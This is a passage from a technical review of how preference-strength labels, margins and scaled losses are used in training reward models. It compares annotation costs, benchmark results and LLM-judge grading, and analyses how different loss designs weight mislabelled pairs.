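The number of judgements that NVIDIA bought for each pair it could use follows from the shares above. The 2025 paper counts 9,125 pairs in the older dataset, and 7,118 is 78% of that, so the 22% is apparently a share of the pairs left after the 10% cut. Then:

share kept = 0.90 × 0.78 = 0.70

judgements per usable pair = 3 / 0.70 = 4.3 with three annotators, or 5 / 0.70 = 7.1 with five

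This is a lot more than one judgement per pair, but the strength label doesn't account for all of the extra judgements. Three binary votes with a unanimity rule would have required just as many. Grading strength adds the time an annotator needs to choose between three strengths after picking a winner.

Wang and colleagues publish neither a price nor a time per comparison. The closest timing comes from *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), whose annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. When they also had to mark the passages they liked and disliked in both answers, they took 455 seconds, only 9% longer. Choosing one of three grades of preference strength is surely less work than marking passages, so it should add less than 36 seconds.

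The table below applies these timings to NVIDIA's share of usable pairs. It uses the same share for three votes and for five, although the true shares probably differ.

| Labels collected | Judgements per usable pair | Annotator time per usable pair |
|---|---|---|
| One binary vote, no filter | 1 | 7 minutes |
| One graded vote, no filter | 1 | under 8 minutes |
| Three binary votes, unanimous pairs only | 4.3 | 30 minutes |
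| Three graded votes, NVIDIA's filters | 4.3 | up to 32 minutes |
| Five graded votes, NVIDIA's filters | 7.1 | up to 54 minutes |

A developer who already pays for several votes per pair can add strength labels cheaply. A developer who pays for one vote and accepts the errors can also add them cheaply, but they will be noisy. Strength labels become expensive when one binary vote would have been enough and the developer now needs several votes to make the strength label dependable.

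Published prices are about as scarce as timings. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) puts one human preference label at $0.67 and one GPT-4 label at $0.06. The human figure uses a Google Cloud price of $0.11 per 50 words for a text of 304 words. It excludes annotator training and the higher rates experts charge. At the same rate per word, a typical HelpSteer2 pair, with roughly 600 words of prompt and answers, would cost about $1.35 per judgement and $6 to $10 per usable pair. NVIDIA probably paid more, since its annotators also checked facts online, rated five qualities and wrote justifications.

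Discarding poor annotators' work raises the cost further. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay all of them and used the answers of only some, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Carefully recruited local students were cheaper by this measure, at $68.75 per 100. The task is very different from grading answers, but a developer who screens annotators for how they use a strength scale would also have to pay for work they discard.

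Requiring expert annotators adds another cost, which is hard to quantify. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA required a relevant degree for science prompts, work experience for programming prompts and fluency for each language. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. NVIDIA also dropped any pair where even one annotator marked both answers as invalid, but it cut the justification to one or two sentences. Binary labels on the same prompts would need the same experts, because an annotator has to know which program works to say which is better.

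Strength labels cost the most relative to what they add when the dataset is old. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset from 2022, has more than 160,000 pairs with only a binary choice. Adding a grade would mean reading every pair again, so the developer would pay for the full judgement and not just the extra 36 seconds. At 419 seconds and $0.67 each, one grade per pair would take about 18,600 hours and cost about $107,000. HH-RLHF's conversations may well be quicker to judge than the long answers that were timed, but collecting three votes per pair would triple both the hours and the cost. This is probably the best argument for inferring margins from data that a developer already has.

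Papers that propose inferred margins usually assert that strength labels are expensive or unreliable without measuring either. Chittepu and colleagues, for example, write that people find it difficult to provide accurate preference scores. But their experiments use scores and comparisons from language models, so they don't test how well people provide either one.

### Rating scales and comparative judgements

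There is better evidence that people rate single items inconsistently. Chittepu and colleagues cite Wadhwa and colleagues (2024) for the finding that annotators who agree on which answer is better may still score the answers inconsistently. They also cite Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), who compared rating scales with best-worst scaling, where an annotator picks the best and worst of a few items. Best-worst scaling was more reliable for judging how positive or negative a phrase is, and Burton and colleagues (2019) found it had an advantage in measuring first impressions of people.

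HelpSteer2's annotators both rated and compared the same language model answers, which makes the dataset useful for testing how well rating differences match direct preferences. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on preference pairs built from rating differences, and it scored 92.9 on RewardBench, compared with 93.7 for a model trained on the direct comparisons.

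The difference was larger for language models trained with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers, the win rate after correcting for length was 40.4% for the model trained on direct comparisons and 32.6% for the one trained on pairs built from ratings. The standard errors are below 2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

These results support asking people to compare answers, but they provide little evidence about strength grades. An annotator who calls an answer "much better" has made a comparison and then placed its size on an absolute scale. The comparison should have the advantages above, but the size may be as inconsistent as any other rating. Chittepu and colleagues therefore propose comparing two preferences instead of rating one. This may not be easier for people, since they would have to read four answers.

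### The plain, margin and scaled losses on the same pairs

Wang and colleagues trained Meta's open language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the 6,766 training pairs with each of the three losses. They used the grades 1, 2 and 3 as margins in the margin loss and as multipliers in the scaled loss. The margins are the same as in Llama 2's large schedule, except that Llama 2 also used zero. They ran the comparison once from the original language model and once from a regression model they had already trained to predict the helpfulness rating of a single answer. The table gives the RewardBench results.

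| Starting point | Loss | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Language model | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Language model | Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression model | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression model | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
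| Regression model | Scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Adding the margin did not change the overall score when training started from the language model, and raised it by 0.3 points when training started from the regression model. The regression model had scored 93.0 before it was trained on any pairs, and training with the margin left that score unchanged. When training started from the language model, the margin raised the safety score by 4.1 points and lowered the reasoning score by 3.1. These changes were probably noise, because both scores changed by less than half a point when training started from the regression model.

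The scaled loss did better, with gains of 1.2 and 1.0 points over the plain loss. Its gain on hard chat was about 3 points from both starting points, which makes it more believable. But the results have no error bars, and scores for every loss were biased upward because Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of each model on RewardBench and reported the highest score. When they removed 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench and retrained their scaled model, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, a larger difference than the margin loss's lead over the plain loss.

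The filters seem to have mattered about as much as the choice of loss. When Wang and colleagues put the pairs with widely spread votes back into the training data, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also averaged all the votes instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3.

Wang and colleagues also trained chat models directly with DPO versions of the three losses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the plain, margin and scaled versions won 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% of comparisons, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, they scored between 52.6 and 52.9, with confidence intervals of nearly 3 points on either side. These differences are too small to support any ranking, though Wang and colleagues write that the scaled version performs best. They didn't run reinforcement learning with reward models trained on the plain or margin loss, so it is unknown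 how the reward model's loss affects the resulting chat model.

### Why scaling might work better than a margin

Wang and colleagues explain the result with a table of losses for different score gaps. The table below shows four of their cases, with the gradient weight added in brackets.

| Score gap | Grade | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.049 (0.05) | 0.127 (0.12) | 0.049 (0.05) |
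| 3 | 3 | 0.049 (0.05) | 0.693 (0.50) | 0.146 (0.14) |
| 1 | 3 | 0.313 (0.27) | 2.127 (0.88) | 0.940 (0.81) |
| −3 | 3 | 3.049 (0.95) | 6.002 (1.00) | 9.146 (2.86) |

HelpSteer2-Preference objects that the margin loss stays high for pairs the model already gets right. With a margin of 3, a pair whose score gap is 3 still has a loss of 0.693, the same as the plain loss for a model that gives both answers the same score. The paper argues that this could lead the model to "optimize away from the correct predictions it has made".

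The gradient always widens the gap, however high the loss is, so this is misleading if it means that the margin pushes such a pair in the wrong direction. The gradient weights are a better argument for scaling. Among pairs with a grade of 3, the margin gives a badly wrong pair (a gap of −3) only twice the weight of a clearly right one (a gap of 3). The plain and scaled losses both give the wrong pair about 20 times the weight, so scaling concentrates on the strong preferences that the model still gets wrong.

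Wang and colleagues also argue that scaling makes the model more robust to labelling errors, because annotators mostly make mistakes on slight preferences, which get the smallest multiplier. But if the strong preference in the table's last row is mislabelled, the scaled loss pushes the model towards the wrong answer almost three times as hard as the margin loss does. HelpSteer2's filters should have removed most such errors, but scaling might lose some of its advantage on data with one vote per pair.

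NVIDIA kept the scaled loss for HelpSteer3-Preference, citing the 2024 comparison without reporting a new one. That comparison rests on RewardBench, which Wang and colleagues no longer consider useful for evaluating the best reward models. They point out that many models now score above 95% and that some of the questions contain clues to the better answer. In the maths problems, for instance, the better answers put the result in a box while the worse ones put it after a heading, so a reward model could learn to prefer the box. They evaluated the new models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench instead, but did not compare the three losses on either benchmark. In Afsharrad and colleagues' results, the margin loss did slightly better than the scaled loss on RM-Bench.

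Chittepu and colleagues compared the two losses in DPO, with six random seeds each. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by language models. They used the difference between the two answers' scores as the preference strength. They then used a separate reward model to measure how often each trained model's answers beat those of a model trained with plain DPO.

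| DPO loss | RewardBench | Accuracy on unseen pairs (%) | Win rate against plain DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.5 ± 0.2 | 71.2 ± 0.2 | |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 75.8 ± 0.3 | 71.2 ± 0.3 | 54.9 ± 0.3 |
| Margin from the scores | 77.5 ± 0.3 | 71.9 ± 0.3 | 61.3 ± 1.2 |
| Scaled by the scores | 77.1 ± 0.3 | 72.1 ± 0.2 | 53.7 ± 0.6 |

This comparison includes a fixed margin, which Meta's and NVIDIA's experiments lack. The fixed margin barely changed the RewardBench score, while the margin from the scores raised it by 2 points, so the strength information, not just the presence of a margin, seems to have helped here. The margin and scaled losses were nearly level on RewardBench and on unseen pairs, but the margin won far more often when the models wrote answers. With two passes through the data instead of one, it lost that lead, as its win rate fell to 56.1% and the scaled loss's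 rose to 59.5%.

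## Strength labels written by a language model

The cheapest way to add strength labels to an old dataset is to generate them with a language model. Grading every pair in HH-RLHF once would cost about $9,600 at GPT-4's 2023 price of $0.06 per label, compared with about $107,000 for human graders. With that saving, a model's grades could be worth buying even if they were much worse than human ones.

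### GPT-4's grades for HH-RLHF

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 grade part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 rated each chosen answer as distinctly superior to the rejected one, more effective, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The grades are close to those Meta used for Llama 2, and the loss is the same. Qin and colleagues don't report the margin they used for each grade.

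Adding the margins raised the reward model's accuracy from 64.26% to 65.56% on the graded pairs and from 60.77% to 61.68% on the HH test set. The paper gives no error bars, but one can estimate them for the HH result. The standard test set has about 8,500 pairs. If the two reward models rank 10% to 20% of the pairs differently, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the 0.9-point gain is probably not just due to chance in the choice of test pairs.

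The gain could still be due to luck in training, since Kaufmann and colleagues' gain of 0.6 points was not significant even over 30 runs. The result on the graded pairs is harder to assess, because Qin and colleagues don't report how many pairs there were or whether the reward model had trained on them. If there were 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy would have a standard error of 1.5 points, which is larger than the gain.

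The reward models in this pilot were also weak. Llama-7B-chat, trained with the plain loss, scored 71.68% on the same test set, 11 points above the pilot's baseline. Margins might help a weak model but do little for a stronger one. This happened with the paper's proposed method, which replaces GPT-4's grades with the average score gap in the batch.

Qin and colleagues also point out that GPT-4's grades were spread over all four levels, while the plain reward model's score gaps clustered around zero. Training with margins spread the gaps out. But margins widen the gaps even if the grades are wrong, so the wider spread isn't evidence that the reward model learned which preferences are strong. The pilot has no control with shuffled grades to test this.

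### INF-ORM and a scaled loss called a margin

Yang, Qu and Tan (2024), in *INF Outcome Reward Model*, used a language model's grades on a larger scale. They took a cleaned version of Skywork's 80,000 preference pairs and had GPT-4o grade each chosen answer as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). They then trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with NVIDIA's scaled loss, multiplied by a constant α:

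−α·d·log σ(Δ)

Here d is the grade. Yang and colleagues later replaced the values 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 3 and 10, and report that this worked better, but give no figures. Suppose GPT-4o had graded the four example pairs, calling A much better, D better, and B and C slightly better. With the values 1, 2 and 3, A gets 19% of the total push on the score gaps and C gets 33%. With 1, 3 and 10, A gets 40% and C gets 21%. Under the new values, a mislabelled pair that GPT-4o calls "much better" also does ten times as much damage as it would under the plain loss.

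The finished model, INF-ORM, scored 95.1 on RewardBench and ranked first in December 2024. It is the average of two 70-billion-parameter models trained with GPT-4o's grades, which scored 94.3 and 94.4 separately. Skywork's Gemma-2-27B model, trained on the same cleaned pairs with the plain loss and no grades, scored 94.3 despite being less than half the size. INF-ORM's lead over Skywork therefore came from merging. The grades may still have helped, because INF-ORM and Skywork's model started from different language models and INF-ORM has an extra layer before its score.

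Yang and colleagues call their loss "scaled BT". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* introduced the word "margin" when it adopted the method as a baseline, though its version of the formula still multiplies the loss. The paper's explanation of the formula repeats, nearly word for word, a sentence that Qin and colleagues wrote about their subtracted margin, so the name may have come from there.

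### Multipliers from good, normal and bad

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* labels each answer, rather than each pair, as good, normal or bad and derives the multiplier from the two labels. A pair gets 1 if both answers have the same label, 3 if the labels are adjacent, and 10 if one answer is good and the other bad. Labelling answers separately takes two judgements for a single pair, but it takes fewer judgements than grading every pair when a prompt has several answers. With four answers, for example, four labels cover all six pairs. The drawback is that two good answers always get a 1, however much better one of them is.

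The paper's own reward model outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, and training raises the probability that the chosen answer gets the higher rating. A second version also uses the quality labels to push bad answers towards ratings of 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and good ones towards 7 to 9. The table compares both with the Bradley-Terry baselines on role-play conversations, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The overall score is the average of pair accuracy and three measures of how well the model finds the best and worst of 5 to 10 answers.

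| Method | Pair accuracy, role-play data only | Overall | Pair accuracy, with general data added | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 70.4 | 63.5 | 73.8 | 66.3 |
| Scaled by 1, 3 or 10 | 71.0 | 64.2 | 75.3 | 67.9 |
| Rating probabilities | 71.3 | 64.3 | 74.4 | 68.1 |
| Rating probabilities and quality labels | 72.1 | 65.4 | 75.8 | 70.2 |

The scaled loss beat the plain loss by 0.7 and 1.6 points overall. The last row is the fairest comparison for the scaled loss because it uses the same labels, and it scored another 1.2 and 2.3 points higher. Quality labels seem more useful for teaching a model what a good answer scores than for deciding how much each pair counts, though these results have no error bars either.

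Six human experts wrote the role-play labels, and at least two had to agree on each one. GPT-4o wrote the labels for the paper's general training data by scoring each answer on several qualities, and people then downgraded wrong answers to maths and coding questions. Adding these labels improved results on both PPE benchmarks at all four model sizes. The gains were larger on the benchmark that tests correctness, at 1.1 to 2.1 points. All four models got worse on RewardBench, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. The paper's suspected cause is noise in the GPT-4o labels, which fits the pattern, since the clearest gains came on the kind of task where people had corrected the labels.

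### Ratings turned into target probabilities

In Margin Matching Preference Optimization, Kim and colleagues turn the difference m between two answers' ratings into a soft target, q = σ(γm). For their reward models, they took GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback, on a scale of 1 to 10, and set γ to 0.5. If GPT-4 rates the chosen answer 8 and the rejected one 6, then

q = σ(0.5 × 2) = σ(1) = 0.73

and training pulls the score gap towards 1. In general, the loss aims for a score gap of half the rating difference. About 6% of the UltraFeedback pairs have no rating difference at all, and for these the target is 0.5, which trains the reward model to score both answers the same. A margin of 0 would still push the chosen answer's score up.

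Kim and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes with the plain loss and with these targets. The RewardBench results below include a fifth category made up of older preference test sets.

| Model | Loss | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Plain | 63.6 | 94.4 | 49.8 | 51.1 | 64.1 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2B | Soft targets | 65.7 | 96.1 | 49.6 | 55.6 | 68.6 | 58.7 |
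| Gemma 7B | Plain | 73.3 | 96.9 | 64.7 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 7B | Soft targets | 74.6 | 96.1 | 70.0 | 77.8 | 64.1 | 64.8 |

Without the older sets, the gain is 2.6 points for the smaller model and about half a point for the larger one. The reasoning score rose by 4.5 points for one model and fell by 6.1 for the other, so scores in single categories are weak evidence.

They also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers to questions from MT-bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10. With 16 answers to choose from, the plain reward models did slightly better at both sizes. With 256 answers, the soft-target models did better, by 0.12 points at 2B and 0.04 at 7B. Soft targets would ideally help more when there are more answers, because a larger set is more likely to include a bad answer that the reward model scores highly by mistake, but the differences here are tiny.

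The better evidence that the ratings matter comes from DPO. Targets based on ratings scored 7.53 on MT-bench, compared with 7.40 for plain DPO and 7.12 when every pair had the same softened target, 0.9 or 0.8. However, GPT-4 wrote the ratings and also graded MT-bench, and Kim and colleagues kept the version of each model that scored best on it. A model that had learned GPT-4's preferences would do well here even if people didn't share them. This can't explain their largest gain, from 6.49 to 7.23, which came from training on Reddit posts with strengths based on users' votes.

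### How well judges grade strength

Most tests of language models as judges check only whether they pick the same winner as people. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human choices 68% to 70.5% of the time and with each other about 82% of the time. INF-ORM's scale has no grade for a chosen answer that the judge considers worse, so GPT-4o could not record such a disagreement. A developer could hide the human label and ask the judge for both a winner and a strength. This needs no extra call and would also flag human labels that may be wrong.

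The most direct measurement of strength comes from *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), in which a language model judge and a person rated source code recovered from compiled programs, before and after a language model had tidied it up. Their ratings ranked the code similarly, with a correlation of 0.77, and both preferred the tidied version in at least 18 of 20 pairs. But the gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's ratings as in the person's. With one human rater and 20 pairs, the exact ratio means little, and the paper notes that either the judge or the person could be wrong.

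Dividing every margin by 2.8 would make the margins between two decent answers too small, because nearly all of the disagreement was about how bad the untidied code was. Dividing by a single number would work if the judge had exaggerated every gap by the same factor.

Judges may do better on ordinary chat data. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared the spread of judges' quality assessments with the spread of people's, and of the tasks it tested, the two were closest on HelpSteer2. But a judge can match the human spread and still give high ratings to the wrong answers. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that judges from Claude Haiku to Claude Opus all had a rank correlation of only 0.43 to 0.44 with HelpSteer2's human helpfulness ratings. Noise in the human ratings explains some of the low correlation, and the raw strength grades that Wang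 and colleagues collected for the same dataset agreed only moderately with one another. But six specialised decision models scored slightly higher, up to 0.498, so human noise probably isn't the whole explanation. A strength calculated by subtracting one rating from another is even less reliable, because it contains the errors of both.

Separate ratings are also inconsistent and coarse. When judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) rated the same answer ten times, at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the most common one. The ratings bunched near the top of the scale and often tied, which would give many pairs a margin of 0.

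A developer who can see the probability that the judge assigns to each rating can partly fix the problem of ties at little extra cost, by averaging the ratings weighted by those probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that taking the most likely rating produced ties in 9% to 20% of cases, and that averaging picked the better answer in 61% to 73% of those ties. The rating scale also matters, but findings on which is best conflict. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that scales as fine as 0 to 100 did slightly better than seven-point ones for rating sentiment and toxicity, while *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the best agreement with people on a scale of 0 to 5.

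It is probably better to show the judge both answers and ask directly for the strength of the preference, as Qin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), some differences barely showed up in ratings from 0 to 10, but direct comparisons detected them, with win rates of 55% to 65%. The judgements there were about which values an answer emphasised, not its quality.

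Direct comparison introduces position bias. In *Automated Concept Discovery*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer 61% of the time, and the other two judges did so 52% to 53% of the time. Grading each pair twice, once in each order, and averaging the grades cancels much of this bias but doubles the cost, to about $19,000 for HH-RLHF at the 2023 price.

Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a judge's preference for long answers, which three of the four judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) had. Such a judge would give larger margins to pairs whose chosen answer is longer, so length would affect the reward model's scores more than if it were trained on the binary labels alone. The judges also differed in other preferences, so switching to another judge would change what else the reward model learns.

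A developer can correct a judge's ratings by fitting them to human ratings, but has to buy the human ratings first. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) compares fifteen ways of making this correction and examines how much human-labelled data they need. For margins, the most useful check would be to have a model regrade HelpSteer2-Preference's 6,766 training pairs, which already have careful human grades, then train one reward model on the human grades and another on the model's. At $0.06 per pair, the new grades would cost about $400.

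## Margins from reward scores, by ensemble and by batch average

The gap between a reward model's scores for two responses is an estimate of how strongly one is preferred. A developer who has trained a reward model on binary labels can compute this gap for every pair without paying for people or a language model to grade them. In 2024, two groups published methods that set margins from these gaps. One method averages the gaps from ten reward models and gives doubtful pairs less weight. The other uses the average gap in the current training batch and gives doubtful pairs more weight.

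### Ten reward models and their average

A group at Fudan University introduced the ensemble method in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* in January 2024. Later that year Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, set it out again. They trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs, shuffling the training order for each. If d_1 to d_10 are the ten models' score gaps for a pair, its strength is their average:

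μ̂ = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_10) / 10

Three pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF show the range of preference strengths. In the first, somebody asks how to study efficiently. The chosen answer is "That's a tough one", while the rejected answer gives a paragraph of sensible advice. The pair's strength is −5.86, so the models score the rejected answer much higher than the chosen one. In the second, somebody asks for help planning outdoor runs and both answers ask a question back. The strength is 0.003. In the third, somebody asks for a singer's home address. The chosen answer refuses, the rejected one claims to give the address, and the strength is 9.16.

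About 25% of HH-RLHF's training pairs had a negative strength, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. That is close to the share annotator error would produce. Wang and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and others that annotators agree only 60% to 70% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and annotators made mistakes independently, that agreement rate implies that each annotator is wrong 18% to 28% of the time.

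Ten models may be more than the method needs. On the three example pairs, the standard deviation across models was 0.75, 0.22 and 0.99, which is small compared with the differences between the pairs, so a single model would have put the pairs in the same order. Averaging matters mostly for pairs with a margin near zero, where a small error can change the sign.

### What the strengths measure

Wang and colleagues checked the strengths against GPT-4's choice of the better answer in each pair of HH-RLHF's validation set. They sorted the pairs by strength, divided them into groups of 500 and counted how often GPT-4 agreed with the human label. It agreed on 95.6% of the pairs in the group with the highest strengths, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest.

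This is good evidence that the ensemble can find wrong labels, since reversing the labels in the weakest group would make them match GPT-4's choices 83.6% of the time. GPT-4 and the reward models might share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, but only a very strong bias would explain the whole pattern.

The check provides less evidence of how much better the chosen answer is, because GPT-4 only named a winner. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a larger gap means the label is more likely to be right. Agreement of 95.6% corresponds to a gap of 3.1, and 16.4% to a gap of −1.6. Both fall within the range of strengths in the group's plot, roughly −2 to 4, so the ensemble seems to measure the probability that a label is right fairly well.

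They also sorted the training pairs by strength, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group. Models trained on the weakest 20% of pairs did worse than guessing on the validation set, and models trained on the next 20% got about half the pairs right. The remaining 60% were useful, but the strongest tenth was not the best group to train on alone. Its training loss fell faster than the other groups' while its validation loss rose, which suggests overfitting. A dataset of preferences between summaries gave similar results.

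The labels of the weakest pairs contradict what the ten models learned from the whole dataset, so a model trained on those pairs alone learns the reverse of the majority pattern. This would happen if annotators had clicked the wrong answer, but also if a minority of them consistently wanted something different, such as shorter answers, so the result doesn't prove that the labels are mistakes.

### Using the strength as a margin or a soft label

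The simplest way to use the strength is to set the margin equal to it, m = μ̂. The formula printed in Wang and colleagues' paper puts μ̂ outside the logistic function, where it would be a constant with no effect on training, but they clearly intend the usual margin loss.

They also turn the preference strength μ̂ into a soft label, q = σ(μ̂), which pulls the score gap towards μ̂. This loss is the soft-target loss of Kim and colleagues with γ = 1 and the ensemble's average in place of GPT-4's ratings. A third version swaps the chosen and rejected answers in pairs that look mislabelled, then applies the margin.

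Suppose the ensemble gives pairs A to D strengths of 2.0, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.0, and a new reward model starts with all its score gaps at zero. The table shows the first push on each gap. A negative number means a push against the original label.

| Pair | Strength | Plain loss | Margin | Soft label | Flip, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
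| C | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.12 | −0.62 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

The margin alone reduces C's share of the total push from 25% to 14%, because a negative margin lowers a pair's weight. The study-advice pair, with a strength of −5.86, would have an initial weight of only 0.003. The margin therefore reduces the influence of suspicious labels, but it never pushes the model against them.

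The losses also behave differently once the new model's gaps equal the ensemble's (Δ = m). The soft-label loss then has zero gradient, while the margin loss still gives every pair a weight of 0.50, so it keeps widening the gaps of right and wrong pairs alike.

In the group's experiments, flipping and smoothing labels both reduced the harm from the weakest 20% of pairs and improved the reward model. Overfitting may also explain why combining a margin with soft labels worked particularly well on the strongest pairs. A margin alone would give them even more weight, but a soft label can limit how far their gaps grow. If a developer subtracts m from the gap in both terms of the softened loss, the gap settles at

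Δ = m + log(q / (1 − q))

With m = 2 and q = 0.9, training stops widening the gap once it reaches 4.2, whereas the margin loss alone would keep widening it without limit.

Wang and colleagues report that their full method makes reinforcement learning more stable and produces better-aligned chat models. This is useful evidence for the preference strengths but much weaker evidence for the margin. The version they call label smoothing with an adaptive margin has no subtracted margin, only the soft target σ(μ̂), so its benefits could come entirely from using less confident targets for doubtful labels.

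### The cost of ten extra training runs

A developer who uses the full ensemble trains eleven reward models instead of one, and the first ten also have to score every pair after training. Training on a pair takes about three times as much computation as scoring it. If each model goes through the data once, the total relative to ordinary training is

(10 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 3) / 3 = 14.3

With three models in the ensemble instead of ten, the total would be five times the ordinary cost.

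The ensemble still costs much less than buying grades. HH-RLHF has 160,000 pairs, and if each answer and its conversation come to 300 tokens (word pieces), one training pass processes 96 million tokens. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, that takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. A GPU that sustains 10^14 operations a second would finish in about 11 hours, which costs $22 at a rental price of $2 an hour. The ensemble would then add about $300, or about a thirtieth of the price of GPT-4's grades for the same pairs. It would still cost less if this estimate were several times too low.

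Larger models need more computation. A 70-billion-parameter ensemble would cost around $3,000 by the same calculation, though a developer could use smaller models to produce the strengths. The group's code repository, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023), includes a copy of HH-RLHF with the strengths already computed and a validation set cleaned by GPT-4.

### The batch average as a margin

Qin and colleagues proposed a margin that needs no extra training runs. They tested GPT-4's strength grades in a pilot, but their main method uses only the scores that the reward model produces during training. Each training step works as follows:

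1. Compute the score gap Δ of every pair in the batch. They used batches of 128 pairs.
2. Average these gaps to get μ.
3. For each pair whose gap is below μ, use the margin loss −log σ(Δ − μ).
4. For every other pair, use the plain loss −log σ(Δ).

The four example pairs have gaps of 2.0, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.0, which average 0.75. Only pairs B and C are below the average, so both get a margin of 0.75.

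| Pair | Score gap | Margin | Weight without margin | Weight with margin | Share of total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | none | 0.12 | 0.12 | 9%, 7% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 27%, 33% |
| C | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 45%, 45% |
| D | 1.0 | none | 0.27 | 0.27 | 19%, 16% |

The method therefore shifts training towards pairs with small or negative gaps, while Meta's schedule gave the largest margins to the clearest preferences. Qin and colleagues, much like Meta, say the purpose of a margin is to teach the model to score very different answers further apart. But their rule does the reverse, giving no margin to a pair that the model already separates well and the same margin to every pair with a below-average gap, however much its two answers differ.

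The threshold also makes the weight jump between pairs with nearly identical gaps. With an average of 0.75, a pair just below the threshold has a weight of 0.50 and a pair just above it has a weight of 0.32. The difference grows during training, and when the average reaches 2, the weights are 0.50 and 0.12.

### What happens to mislabelled pairs

Qin and colleagues claim that the margin reduces the effect of noisy data by helping the model filter out inconsistencies from ambiguous or incorrect preferences. But nothing in the algorithm removes a suspicious pair or lowers its weight. If pair C is mislabelled, the margin raises its weight from 0.62 to 0.78, so training moves the model further towards the wrong answer.

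The damage is limited because C's share of the total stays at 45%, as the other low-gap pair, B, gains even more. Adam's updates depend mostly on these shares, so C would have about as much influence as before. A pair's weight also can't exceed 1, so a margin can't raise it much for a pair that the model ranks the wrong way. For a pair with a gap of −1, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 1.31 to 2.13, according to Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, but it raises the gradient weight only from 0.73 to 0.88.

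But the problem gets worse as training goes on. If the batch average reaches 2 while C stays at −0.5, the margin raises C's weight from 0.62 to 0.92.

The ensemble results suggest that many of the pairs that receive the margin are bad ones. Qin and colleagues report that score gaps are skewed to the right, which usually puts the average above the median, so their margin should apply to more than half of the pairs. On HH-RLHF, which Qin and colleagues also used, the Fudan group found that training on the weakest 20% of pairs harmed the model and that it learned almost nothing from the next 20%. If the score gaps during training resemble the preference strengths estimated by the ensemble, most of the pairs that receive the margin come from this bottom 40%.

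Some low-gap pairs are correct and hard, and the benefit of giving those extra weight could outweigh the harm of giving errors extra weight. Qin and colleagues could have tested this directly by swapping a known fraction of the labels and checking whether the method loses less accuracy than the plain loss, but they didn't. Ordinary test accuracy can't settle the question, because the test labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels. Accuracy on the GPT-4-cleaned validation set from *MOSS-RLHF* would be better evidence.

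### Accuracy and win rates

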